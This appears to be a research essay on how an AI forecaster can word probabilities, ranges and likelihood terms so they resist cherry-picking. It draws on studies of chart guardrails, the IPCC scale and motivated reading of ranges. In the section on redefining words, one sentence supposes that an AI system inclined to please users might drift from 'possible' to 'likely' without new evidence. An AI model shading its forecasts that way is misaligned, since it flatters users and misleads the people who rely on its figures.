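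Here is how a model might describe the port forecast without thinking about quotation:

> The port has a 35% chance of opening on time. The chance is 60% if the funding vote passes and 10% if it doesn't. Planning is on schedule, though most comparable ports opened late.

The figures are all correct. But a supporter can quote "the outlook is good" or "Planning is on schedule" word for word, and the third sentence needs only the removal of "then" to become an unconditional forecast of 60%. The overall probability comes last, as it does in the answers of Metaculus's own bots, and the sentence that contains it mentions neither a port nor a date. A more careful version would be:

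> As of December 2026, the new terminal has a 35% chance of unloading its first commercial ship by the end of 2030. Winning the funding vote would raise that chance to 60%, and losing it would lower it to 10%. Even with planning on schedule, the terminal will more likely miss the 2030 date than meet it, partly because most comparable ports opened late.

Someone who stops after the first sentence now has the main forecast. In the second sentence, the word "would" shows that the 60% is conditional, and the vote it depends on is in the same clause. A supporter who wants to present 60% as the forecast has to paraphrase, and an opponent can then compare the paraphrase with the original. The good news about planning is now part of a sentence about the likely delay, so it is harder to quote by itself.

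The first sentence includes the forecast's date because even a correct quotation can go out of date. Replying to July's announcement of parity, Good Judgment pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had won every quarterly tournament "by a large margin". The summer tournament then ended in a virtual tie between the professionals and the best bots. Repeating that statement without its date now gives a false impression of how the professionals and the bots compare.

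The new version's second sentence lacks the 2030 deadline, and an opponent can still quote "most comparable ports opened late" from the third. The writer could repeat the deadline and add another qualifier, but the text is already harder to read, with 64 words in three sentences compared with 44 words in six in the first version. If every figure came with all its conditions, some readers would stop before reaching the important figures. It seems best to be strict about including qualifiers in headings, opening sentences and conditional probabilities, where partial quotation does the most damage, and more relaxed elsewhere.

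The evidence for this advice is indirect. The triclosan chains show that separate facts get lost, but the researchers did not test whether people keep facts together when the wording joins them. Before showing users a draft, a developer could at least search it for the most misleading excerpt.

### Context that travels with a chart

A chart is as easy to quote selectively as a paragraph. Many websites let users choose which country or share price to plot, so a user can pick one that looks impressive and post the chart with a flattering caption. A guardrail is context that the website adds to the chart automatically, so that the selected line never appears alone. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (Nadib, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, in which plain gray comparison lines helped people notice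 cherry-picking and made them more skeptical. More complicated statistical displays did not work, presumably because they were hard to understand.

The new experiment tested which lines to add. In it, 487 people saw charts of either COVID-19 infections in one country or one company's share price. The charts had captions such as "one of the best investments", although all the countries and shares were slightly worse than average. Each participant saw one plain chart and two with guardrails, usually five gray dashed lines. Some guardrails showed percentiles of the whole dataset, or real countries or companies close to those percentiles. Others showed typical members of different clusters, similar countries or companies that ChatGPT-5 had chosen, or a random selection.

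Participants estimated where the highlighted country or share ranked on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, guardrails reduced their error by 5.3 points for COVID-19 and 3.25 points for shares. Participants also rated charts with guardrails about 1.5 points higher, on a seven-point scale, for giving enough context. The improvement in accuracy is modest, but these gains are useful because a website can add guardrails without any effort from the user.

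Guardrails also raised trust in the charts by about half a point, which is a concern because the captions were misleading. A reader might reasonably trust a chart more when it shows more data and still reject its caption, but the experiment did not separate trust in the chart from trust in the caption. Random lines raised trust about as much as carefully chosen ones, but for shares they improved accuracy less, so Nadib and colleagues call random lines a possible "false friend".

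Showing similar countries caused a different problem. For Belarus, the guardrail showed Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Serbia. Many participants liked such comparisons, but a group of similar countries can be unusual by world standards. In the COVID-19 charts, people who saw similar countries judged the overall ranking less accurately than people who saw no guardrail. A guardrail can thus become a form of cherry-picking if its designer chooses the comparison badly.

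An AI forecaster could apply the idea to its own charts. If a user selected the port's chances with funding, the system would keep the overall forecast and the forecast without funding in gray behind it. If a user selected the run that gave 44%, the other four runs would stay visible. These comparisons come from the forecast itself, so the system has less freedom in choosing them than it would in choosing "similar ports". But the experiment used past data, and people may read charts of uncertain future outcomes differently.

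Anyone determined to mislead can crop the image, redraw the chart or type "60%" into a post. Guardrails and self-contained sentences mainly help with people who share whatever is easiest to copy.

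## Likelihood words and the IPCC scale

Many organizations prefer words to numbers and try to make the words precise by defining them in advance. The best-known definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments. An AI forecaster could adopt them immediately, but experiments with thousands of readers suggest that definitions help little unless the number appears next to the word, and that even a well-defined word can steer readers toward one side.

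### Seven terms and five levels of confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven main likelihood terms. The last column of the table shows what each would mean if writers always chose the strongest term that fits.

| Term | IPCC definition | If writers always chose the strongest term |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 99–100% |
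| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 1–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The definitions overlap because "likely" extends to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that this is not intuitive, since a reader could reasonably think "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. The overlap also lets people play down a forecast without breaking the rules. Someone who dislikes a 95% forecast can correctly call the event "likely", although nobody can correctly call a 70% chance "very likely".

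A separate scale describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. Confidence can be very high even when the likelihood is not. For example, we can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

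Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability, but the mistake is easy to make. Earlier IPCC guidance gave the confidence levels numerical meanings, and "high confidence that the port will open" sounds like a probability to anyone who hasn't read the guidance note. An AI forecaster could avoid this by describing its evidence in ordinary words, such as "35%, based on only a few comparable ports".

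### Why the IPCC fixed its words

According to O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, only the working group on physical science used special language for uncertainty in the IPCC's first report. The IPCC first tried a common approach in its third report, but author teams adapted it chapter by chapter, which didn't make the findings clearer to readers. For the fourth report, each of the three working groups could choose its own method. An independent review in 2010 recommended a shared standard, and the guidance note followed that November.

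Scientists wanted consistent wording, so that a reader could assume "likely" means the same in a chapter on rainfall as in a chapter on sea level. Governments also cared, because they approve the summary of each report sentence by sentence and often ask the authors to clarify how certain a statement is. O'Reilly suggests that authors now use the fixed language more partly because they expect these questions.

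Some delegates also use the scale to slow approval. At the 2021 approval session, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" and preferred "main" to "dominant", arguing that "dominant" was not calibrated language. Germany wanted stronger wording and asked why one finding was called "virtually certain" instead of stated as a fact. A fixed vocabulary reduces arguments about what a word means, but people with a stake in the text can still argue about which word to use.

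The IPCC does not seem to have changed the scale for its seventh assessment, which began in 2023. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the framework had stayed the same since 2010 despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently. None of the twelve cross-cutting topics the IPCC (2025) listed when planning the seventh assessment concerned the language of uncertainty. *Background material* (2026), a paper for an IPCC workshop that February, still cites the 2010 note. A change remains possible because the panel is due to review its procedures, but work on the reports is already under way, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of the physical science volume for August to October 2026.

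### How people read the words

The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested the scale in 2009. They showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw the numbers next to each term. The last group gave the answers that agreed best with the IPCC's definitions. Their ranges were also narrower, and their estimates did not shift as far toward 50%.

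A much larger study followed in 2014, with 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages, and almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample interpreted the statements as probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended. When people had to look up the definitions, their best estimates fell within the IPCC's range only 27% of the time. Including numbers in the sentence raised this to 40%.

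Estimates fell within the official range least often for the extreme terms. With the separate table, only 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" and 19% for "very likely" did so, compared with 37% for "unlikely" and 38% for "likely". This is partly because "very likely" covers only 10 percentage points while "likely" covers 34, and an estimate is more likely to fall within a wider range. But Budescu also found that the official ranges for the extreme terms are much narrower than what people mean when they use those terms themselves.

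In a 2012 American survey cited by Wintle and colleagues, respondents put "unlikely" at 44% on average and "likely" at 54%, although most people would call the two words opposites. But these averages don't show how the individual answers were spread. If 60 readers in 100 take "unlikely" to mean 25% and the other 40 answer 70%, the average is 43%, even though most readers understood the word roughly as the IPCC does. Some people may also answer 50% because they don't know how to turn a word into a number.

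For cherry-picking, the spread between readers matters more than the average. Wintle and colleagues report that in Budescu's studies, people's interpretations of likelihood words were related to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Motivated reading could explain this, but people who already expected little warming might also have assumed that the IPCC meant a lower number. Wintle's team found no significant relationship between political orientation and best estimates in their own experiment, which used sentences from American intelligence reports. But about half of the participants were Australian, and many may not have cared much how the forecasts turned out.

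*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that language models use likelihood words differently from people, so readers may also misunderstand a forecast when an AI system chooses the words. A developer who still wanted to use words might limit the model to those that people read most consistently. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people's readings of "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" overlap enough to support a standard scale. Even so, in one older study among the human data that the first paper uses, the middle half of readings for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%.

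### A table, a tooltip or a number in brackets

American intelligence agencies have their own scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It also has seven terms, but their ranges don't overlap. For example, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%.

Wintle and colleagues used this scale to compare ways of showing definitions to readers. Their 924 participants read eight sentences from intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the full table, a third could hover over a word to see its range in a tooltip, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word.

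The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two overlap by 10 points (5% to 15%) and together span 19 points (1% to 20%), so the score is 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the standard | Best estimates within the official range |
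|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table and the tooltip failed mostly because people didn't use them. Only 47% of the people with the link clicked on it, typically for two of the eight sentences. Of the people with tooltips, 46% said they had used them, for an average of 4.5 sentences. Only 4 of 12 people in a pilot had noticed the tooltip, so the researchers added instructions pointing it out. A tooltip on an ordinary website, without such instructions, would probably be used even less.

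Even people who looked up a definition scored 44% with the table and 49% with the tooltip, well below the bracket group. This comparison probably makes the table and the tooltip look more effective than they are, because people who choose to look up a definition are likely to be more careful readers than average.

A narrower range lowers the score, even if it lies entirely within the official one. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–70%, for example, scores only 10/25, or 40%, against the official 55–80%. A score of 66% therefore doesn't mean that a third of readers misunderstood. The share of best estimates within the official range is easier to interpret and shows the same pattern.

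A range in brackets also stays with the sentence when someone copies it, unlike one in a tooltip or a linked table. But with "likely (55–80%)", a supporter can still quote 80% and an opponent 55%. Budescu recommends that authors always give numbers with the words and narrow the range when they know more, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)". The IPCC goes further in its own note, preferring a numerical range or a full distribution without the word when there is enough information. An AI forecaster has usually calculated a specific probability before it picks a word, so there is little reason to give only the standard range.

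Defining the terms closer to their everyday meanings would also help. Budescu and several colleagues based new ranges for the four terms on how Americans understood them, then checked the ranges against estimates from Britain and Australia. About 40% of the estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the IPCC's. This improvement is about as large as the one from adding brackets in the 2014 study.

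Even if everyone understood a scale perfectly, people could still choose between scales. A 35% chance that the port will open on time is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, but "unlikely" on the American intelligence scale, which uses that word for 20–45%. The supporter can cite climate scientists, and the opponent can cite intelligence analysts. If both descriptions include "(35%)", listeners can at least see that the two sides are talking about the same forecast.

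### Redefining a word afterwards

The experiments on the IPCC scale show that people read likelihood words differently, but not that they exploit the words to reach a conclusion they want. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, directly tested whether people do this in accounting, where they often have a preferred conclusion. For instance, an auditor who wants to approve a client's accounts has a reason to play down the risk that something is wrong with them.

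Piercey expected people to be bolder with words than with numbers because words are easier to redefine later. Someone who called a bad outcome "somewhat possible" rather than "10%" can explain, if it happens, that the phrase always allowed for a serious risk. The new meaning is close enough to the old one to sound honest.

As predicted, motivated people's assessments in the experiment were more biased in words than in numbers, yet the verbal assessments seemed easier to justify. *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?* (Piercey, 2006), a dissertation on auditors' working papers, reports the same pattern, but it is by the same researcher and probably part of the same line of work. Earlier research had often found little difference between probabilities assessed in words and in numbers, so the difference may appear mainly when people have something to gain.

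We can calculate how much redefinition is worth. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 75% chance and calls it "likely" in the IPCC's sense. If the event happens, the forecaster says that "likely" meant 100%, for a Brier score of 0. If it doesn't, the forecaster says that it meant 66%, for a score of 0.66² = 0.4356. The expected score is

0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.4356 = 0.109.

An honest forecast of 75% has an expected score of 0.1875, where lower is better. A forecaster who uses a likelihood word and defines it only after the outcome looks much more accurate than one who gave a number, without knowing anything more. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster commits to a number before the outcome is known.

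Piercey's participants made assessments themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would twist someone else's words to the same degree. It applies most directly to people who put a forecast into their own words, such as an adviser who reports the model's 35% as "a realistic prospect". An AI system that tends to please its users might also drift more readily from "possible" to "likely" during a conversation than from 35% to 60% without new evidence, but Piercey tested only people.

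### Words that point up or down

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still draw readers' attention to opposite outcomes. "There is a small chance that the port will open on time" makes people think about how it could happen, while "It is unlikely that the port will open on time" makes them think about what could go wrong. Psychologists call this property directionality, and they often measure it by asking people to finish a sentence that ends in "because".

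Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, studied the effects of negative phrases such as "unlikely" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, participants read about a possible flood and chose between a reason it might happen and a reason it might not. When the flood was described as "unlikely", 91% chose the reason it might not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 21% when it was described as "a small possibility". Yet people gave the two phrases similar numerical probabilities, about 19% and 15%.

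The second experiment, with 481 people, compared the same two phrases. One group completed a sentence by giving an amount of sea level rise that was "unlikely", and the other by giving an amount that was "a small possibility". Both groups had a graph showing how many climate models predicted each amount. In the "unlikely" group, 60% picked an amount outside the range of the models' predictions, compared with 11% in the other group. Most participants understood the graph, and those who did picked such amounts just as often as those who didn't.

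Picking an amount that no model predicts is not really a mistake, because such a rise is unlikely and the IPCC's definition of "unlikely" goes down to 0%. But if people mostly connect the word with outcomes outside the evidence, they may dismiss an outcome that several models predict and that has a 20% chance of happening.

"Unlikely" also made scientists seem to disagree. In the second experiment, 48% of participants thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with the other scientists in a discussion, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". People often use "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too sure, which may explain this result.

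In the fifth experiment, 802 people read one of four statements about the chance of 3 °C of global warming. The table shows the average number of scientists out of 100 they thought would agree, and how many people focused on the warming reaching 3 °C rather than falling short.

| Statement about 3 °C of warming | Scientists thought to agree | Participants who focused on reaching 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
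| "Unlikely" to reach it | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" of reaching it | 59 | 75% |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching it | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" not to reach it | 40 | 39% |

The wording did not change how concerned people were in this experiment, but in the sixth, the "small probability" wording caused more concern. The effect on perceived agreement also depended on what people already expected, and it shrank or disappeared for projections based on high emissions, which exceeded many participants' expectations. Directionality clearly affects what people think about, but it affects their conclusions less consistently.

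Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a small probability" for unlikely outcomes that the evidence supports. This makes sense for severe droughts or floods, which people may need to prepare for even if they probably won't happen. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study with a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability".

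The advice is harder to follow when a forecast is contested. An AI system helps the supporters if it tells the hearing that the port has "a chance" of opening on time, and helps the opponents if it says this is "unlikely". Using numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. In the table, "a 10–33% probability" turned attention toward the event about as strongly as "a small probability" did, so "a 35% chance of opening on time" may slightly favor the supporters.

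The simplest remedy is to give both probabilities: "The port has a 35% chance of opening on time and a 65% chance of opening late or not at all." Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest this when framing could affect how people respond, for example by giving the chances of both dying and surviving. Either half can still be quoted alone, but it is true, and readers can work out the other half from it.

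### The case for words

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, which Budescu says they find more natural and intuitive. But in 1990 the psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen described a "preference paradox", in which people like to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. An AI forecaster can easily produce numbers, so the listener's preference for them should probably count for more.

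Likelihood words can also imply advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words communicated implicit recommendations more clearly than they communicated probabilities, while numbers did the reverse. A patient might welcome a doctor's hint that a treatment is worth trying, but a hidden recommendation is a drawback in a forecast that both sides of a dispute will read. An AI system can instead give any recommendation in a separate sentence, with its reasons.

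The strongest objection to numbers is that they suggest false precision. If five runs of a model gave forecasts from 28% to 44%, they can't show that the answer is 35% rather than 36%. Vague words avoid that impression, but they hide how uncertain the forecast is, since a reader can't tell from "unlikely" whether the runs differed by two percentage points or twenty.

Rounder numbers may be a good compromise. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that used numbers out of ten next to its likelihood words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Some analysts resisted at first because numbers, especially percentages, might look scientifically measured. They got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to the judgments in their reports.

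Rounding a forecast to the nearest tenth changes it by at most five percentage points, which worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.05² = 0.0025. That is a small loss for the port, whose expected score is 0.2275. Rounding matters much more for rare events, because a 1% chance of a disaster would become zero.

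## Point probabilities, ranges and one-sided bounds

Publishing a range lets readers quote either end and leaves them to guess what lies between. If five runs of a model give forecasts from 28% to 44%, for example, one reader can cite 28% and another 44%, even though the range may seem more honest than a single figure of 35%. A range is hardest to quote selectively when it comes with a central figure and a stated probability, though some readers will still believe what they like.

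### Three forecasts that look alike

"The port has a 35% chance of opening on time" gives the probability of an event but doesn't show how much evidence supports the figure or what could change it.

The forecast "The new terminal has an 80% chance of costing between $1.1 billion and $2.4 billion" gives a range for a quantity. The final bill will show whether the cost fell inside the range, and a calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges contain the true value 80% of the time. But suppose the council has budgeted $2 billion and wants to know the chance of going over. The forecast is consistent with any answer from 0% to 100%. The chance would be 0% if the 80% all lay below $2 billion and the other 20% below $1.1 billion. It would be 100% if the 80% all lay above $2 billion and the other 20% above $2.4 billion. Nobody would believe either extreme, but the forecast is also consistent with many believable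 answers between them.

"The chance of opening on time is between 25% and 45%" puts a range around a probability. The port will either open on time or not, and neither outcome can show whether the range was right. The range might mean that the runs disagreed, that the evidence is thin, or that the forecaster expects the figure to stay within those limits as news arrives. The last would be wrong here, because the funding vote will move the forecast to either 60% or 10%.

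A range around a probability also doesn't change how likely the event is. If a forecaster thinks that 25% and 45% are equally good estimates, the chance that the port opens on time is

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.35.

The range can still help readers judge how firm the estimate is. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) tested such ranges in mock intelligence reports. According to a review for the European Food Safety Authority, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), the written account of the evidence swayed people's judgments strongly when it came with a single probability, and less when it came with a range. Once people knew the outcome, they also found the source more credible if it had given a range. This mainly benefits the forecaster, because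 a range is harder to prove wrong. A plain remark about the evidence next to the 35% conveys the same caution without giving each side a different number to quote.

### What readers imagine inside a range

Hart and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw a range with no further information and chose how likely they thought the different values in it were. Most people thought either that all the values were equally likely or that the middle ones were more likely, in roughly equal numbers. More numerate people tended to favor the middle values. Between 8% and 12%, depending on the topic, thought the values near the ends were the most likely. The answers were similar whether the range described a quantity or a probability.

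None of these readers contradicted the forecast, so a range leaves people room to interpret it in ways that suit them. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed that displays of uncertainty also be judged by how much they enhance motivated reasoning. An accurate, easy-to-read display could still do badly by this standard.

They tested the idea in two studies. According to Gustafsson and colleagues, one forecast was that a law allowing people to carry concealed guns would reduce the number of sexual assaults by between 500 and 9,000. Participants chose among pictures of distributions that made all values equally likely, the middle values more likely, or the values toward one end more likely. People who favored gun rights tended to choose distributions that made the middle or higher values more likely, while people less favorable to guns typically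 thought the lower values were more likely.

Climate forecasts showed the same pattern. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, when people were given a range for the rise in global temperature, those more accepting of climate change tended to choose the middle or higher values. Those less accepting of it tended to think all values were equally likely or the lower ones were more likely.

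Such readers could quote the same range correctly and still differ by more than 2,800 assaults in the average reduction they expect. If the likelihood rises steadily between a reduction of 500 assaults and one of 9,000, the average reduction is about 6,170. If it falls steadily, the average is about 3,330.

The effect remained after Dieckmann and colleagues controlled for numeracy and for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so it is unlikely that one side was simply worse at reading ranges. Readers' prior beliefs could still explain the difference as well as their wishes could, but for a forecaster choosing a format, why readers interpret the same range differently matters less than whether the format allows it.

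In the second study, some participants also saw a graphic in which the likelihood was highest near the center of the range and fell toward both ends. The bias persisted among people who saw only the range, but shrank substantially among those who saw the graphic, and in one instance disappeared. Hart and colleagues conclude that people interpret ranges in a motivated way "only if they are given the opportunity". That is slightly too strong, since in other instances the bias weakened without disappearing. The result is still some of the most direct evidence that forecasters can reduce motivated reading by adding information that a range leaves out.

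Words and numbers can also partly convey which values in a range are more likely. In the earlier experiment, adding a best estimate and a confidence level to a range made people less likely to think that all values were equally likely or that the ends were the most likely.

Some people focus on an extreme value even when they are given a best estimate. In one early study, people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in 1 person in a million, but that the real figure could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest figure was correct. In two other studies that Hart and colleagues cite, about a fifth of people focused on an extreme value. Some may distrust the source, and others may choose an end of the range because it helps their case. The review suggests that communicators could publish a narrower range with less extreme ends,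 but warns that critics may then accuse them of hiding the worst cases.

### Why a wide range can look less certain

A wider range is more likely to contain the true value. If one forecast gives a sea-level rise of 20 to 60 cm and another gives 30 to 50 cm, the first is right whenever the second is. But the wider range gives people less information about what to expect, so they may reasonably describe it as less certain.

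*Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments on this double meaning. In the first five, 923 people compared forecasts from invented teams of climate scientists, such as warming of 1.1 to 6.4 °C from one team and 2.2 to 5.4 °C from another. Most people said the wide forecast conveyed more uncertainty. When asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, about a quarter chose the narrow one and only about 40% chose the wide one, although the wide one had to be at least as likely to be correct.

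In the sixth experiment, the researchers explained to 105 students in Oslo that a wide range can be seen as a sign of uncertainty or as more certain to be correct than a narrow one. The students found the first view slightly more intuitive, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Numeracy made no clear difference to this preference.

Advocates can use whichever meaning suits them. A supporter of the port can cite a wide cost range as something that experts are "very sure" about, while an opponent can cite the same range as proof that the experts have no idea what the port will cost. Forecasters also have an incentive to make ranges too narrow, because participants in one of the experiments thought the narrow range reflected more expertise.

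Stating a range's probability helps readers judge how certain it is. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability. They suggest giving both a narrow range and a wide one, so that readers can see what to expect and how wrong that expectation might be. Their experiments did not test this format, and they acknowledge that two ranges further complicate an already complicated subject.

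### "Up to", "at least" and "could"

Someone who wants a bigger or smaller number can quote only one end of a range. An opponent of the terminal can cite the cost forecast to say that it "could cost up to $2.4 billion", and a supporter can cite the same forecast to say that it "could cost as little as $1.1 billion". Both phrases also make the ends of an 80% range sound like limits. If the remaining 20% is split evenly above and below the range, there is a 10% chance that the terminal will cost more than $2.4 billion.

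The word "could" is especially convenient because it sets no minimum probability. In a lecture, Teigen (2025, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*) describes asking students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. Asked to complete "In this lottery, it is possible to win …", 80% wrote $1,000. They wrote $1,000 again when "almost impossible" replaced "possible". Both answers were true, since each ticket had a 1 in 1,000 chance of the top prize.

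Teigen and colleagues found the same thing with more ordinary quantities. When people saw how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and had to say how long such a battery "can" last, they tended to give an extreme value that few batteries reached. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, call this the extremity effect and examine it in climate forecasts. Someone who writes "the terminal could cost $2.4 billion" may only mean that this is possible, but readers can't tell from the sentence whether the probability is 40% or 0.4%.

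Replacing "could" with "is likely to" doesn't solve this problem. Teigen reports a study in which people saw a distribution of possible costs for a highway. Costs of $100 million to $110 million, in the middle of the distribution, had only a 16% chance, but 79% of participants called them likely. Few called the highest or lowest costs likely, though these also had a 16% chance. People seem to call an amount likely when it is typical, so defining "likely" as a probability above 60% won't help them interpret a "likely" cost.

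One-sided bounds on probabilities have a similar effect. The port's 35% can be described as either "more than 30%" or "less than 40%". Hart and colleagues describe experiments by Hohle and Teigen in which "more than" made people think about how an event might happen and "less than" made them think about why it might not. Most people assumed the actual probability was close to the stated bound, even though "more than 30%" allows anything up to 100%. The two wordings may produce similar estimates while drawing attention to opposite outcomes.

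People also took "more than" as a hint that the probability was rising and "less than" as a hint that it was falling. A real revision can have a similar effect. In another study covered by the review, a 30% chance seemed less remote when it had risen from 20% than when it had fallen from 40%. If an AI forecaster updates its figures every week, a supporter can therefore compare the latest figure with whichever earlier one makes the forecast seem to be improving.

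Bounds are still useful for very rare events, when a forecaster can't tell 0.2% from 0.4% and rounding would give zero. Even then, "between 0.1% and 1%" is better than "less than 1%", which a reader could take to include no risk at all. In one experiment, people were slightly more suspicious of a risk estimate when its lower end was zero than when it was 1 in 10 million.

### Exact numbers and stubborn hopes

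A single exact number prevents honest disagreement about what the forecast is, but it does not prevent all these problems. A trial with 399 American women shows that people can report the number correctly and still expect something else.

Strueder, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Motivated Interpretations of Survival Rates in Icon Arrays*, asked the women to imagine giving birth after only 22 weeks of pregnancy. Each woman saw an icon array, a picture of 100 small symbols that each stand for one baby, showing how many such babies survive with intensive care. The survival rate was 15 in 100 for some women and 45 in 100 for others. The researchers suspected that people might dismiss these figures as about other babies, so they tested a reflection question. Half of the women had to say what the picture meant for their own baby's percentage chance of survival, while the other half only had to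 say how many babies out of 100 would survive.

Nearly everyone understood the picture. Of the women who answered about their own baby, 92% gave the correct figure, as did 99% of the others. All of them then used a sliding scale with no numbers to give their "gut-level" belief about their own baby's chance of survival. Among the women who had answered only about babies in general, the average was 41 points out of 100 when the survival rate was 15%, and 56 points when it was 45%. The reflection question did not significantly reduce this optimism.

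People may place 15% too high on any scale without numbers, so the researchers also asked about drawing a blue marble from a jar with the same odds. The women gave significantly lower answers for the marble than for the baby. Many also knew they were being hopeful, since 49% said they would be more optimistic than the doctor's numbers.

Their hopes also seemed to matter more for their decisions than the survival rate did. About two-thirds of the women chose intensive care over care that would only keep the baby comfortable, and raising the survival rate from 15% to 45% made no significant difference. Of those whose gut-level estimates were above the median, 91% chose intensive care, compared with 41% of the rest. This doesn't prove that optimism drove the choice, because women who put more value on preserving life were also more likely to choose intensive care.

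An earlier study by some of the same researchers found similar optimism whether women saw an icon array or only the numbers, so the icon array probably did not cause it. *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* reports three studies in which people calculated more accurately with icons than with text, but their estimates also depended more on what they already believed.

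A port stirs much less emotion than a premature baby, and the women in the trial were reacting to an imagined situation. Even so, the trial is a reason not to expect much from asking readers to state the overall chance before they read the details. A supporter of the port may type "35%" and remain convinced that this port will turn out well.

Leaving out uncertainty can give readers' existing attitudes more influence. Hart and colleagues describe a study by Kuhn in which people's attitudes toward the environment predicted how risky they thought a hazard was. The link was weaker when people saw a range centered on a best estimate than when they saw an estimate with no mention of uncertainty. It did not weaken in the same way when Kuhn presented the two ends of the range as the conclusions of sources with opposing biases. A range seems to help most when it surrounds a best estimate, and least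 when it looks like a dispute in which readers can choose a side.

### Stating both sides

Even an exact probability can be framed in two ways. In Teigen's example, a 20% chance of a new pandemic within ten years sounds alarming, but an 80% chance of no pandemic sounds reassuring. The IPCC's guidance note suggests giving both figures when framing could matter, but there is little evidence about how well that works.

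The European Food Safety Authority tested different ways of stating the same uncertainty in focus groups with 39 people, including officials, campaigners, industry representatives and members of the public. One statement gave about an 80% chance that the most exposed consumers were within the safe level for a substance, and another gave about a 20% chance that they exceeded it. People's views of the risk stayed fairly stable after the 80% version, but the 20% version made them reconsider, with some then thinking the risk was higher and others lower. No group had a majority that preferred a statement combining the two.

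This is weak evidence against combining them. The groups were small, they considered only one statement in both framings, and people may prefer a shorter sentence even if it gives them a more one-sided impression. In a follow-up survey with over 1,900 responses, many more people ranked the positive framing as clearest, but the survey always showed it first.

For the port, it makes sense to pair the 35% with the 65% once, in the sentence people are most likely to quote. Doing the same for every figure would put twice as many numbers on the page and give a campaigner more to choose from.

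### A cost forecast with two ranges

A forecaster might summarize the terminal's cost as "likely to be between $1.1 billion and $2.4 billion". With a median and two stated ranges, the forecast becomes:

> As of December 2026, if the city builds the new terminal, the final cost is as likely to be above $1.6 billion as below it. The cost has a 50% chance of being between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion, and an 80% chance of being between $1.1 billion and $2.4 billion. It is as likely to be above each range as below it.

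Each piece of information added to a forecast narrows what a reader can conclude without contradicting it. The table shows this for the chance of exceeding the council's $2 billion budget.

| Information in the forecast | Possible chance of exceeding $2 billion |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of $1.1–2.4 billion | 0–100% |
| The same, with 10% on either side | 10–90% |
| The same, with a median of $1.6 billion | 10–50% |
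| The same, with a 50% chance of $1.4–1.9 billion and 25% on either side | 10–25% |

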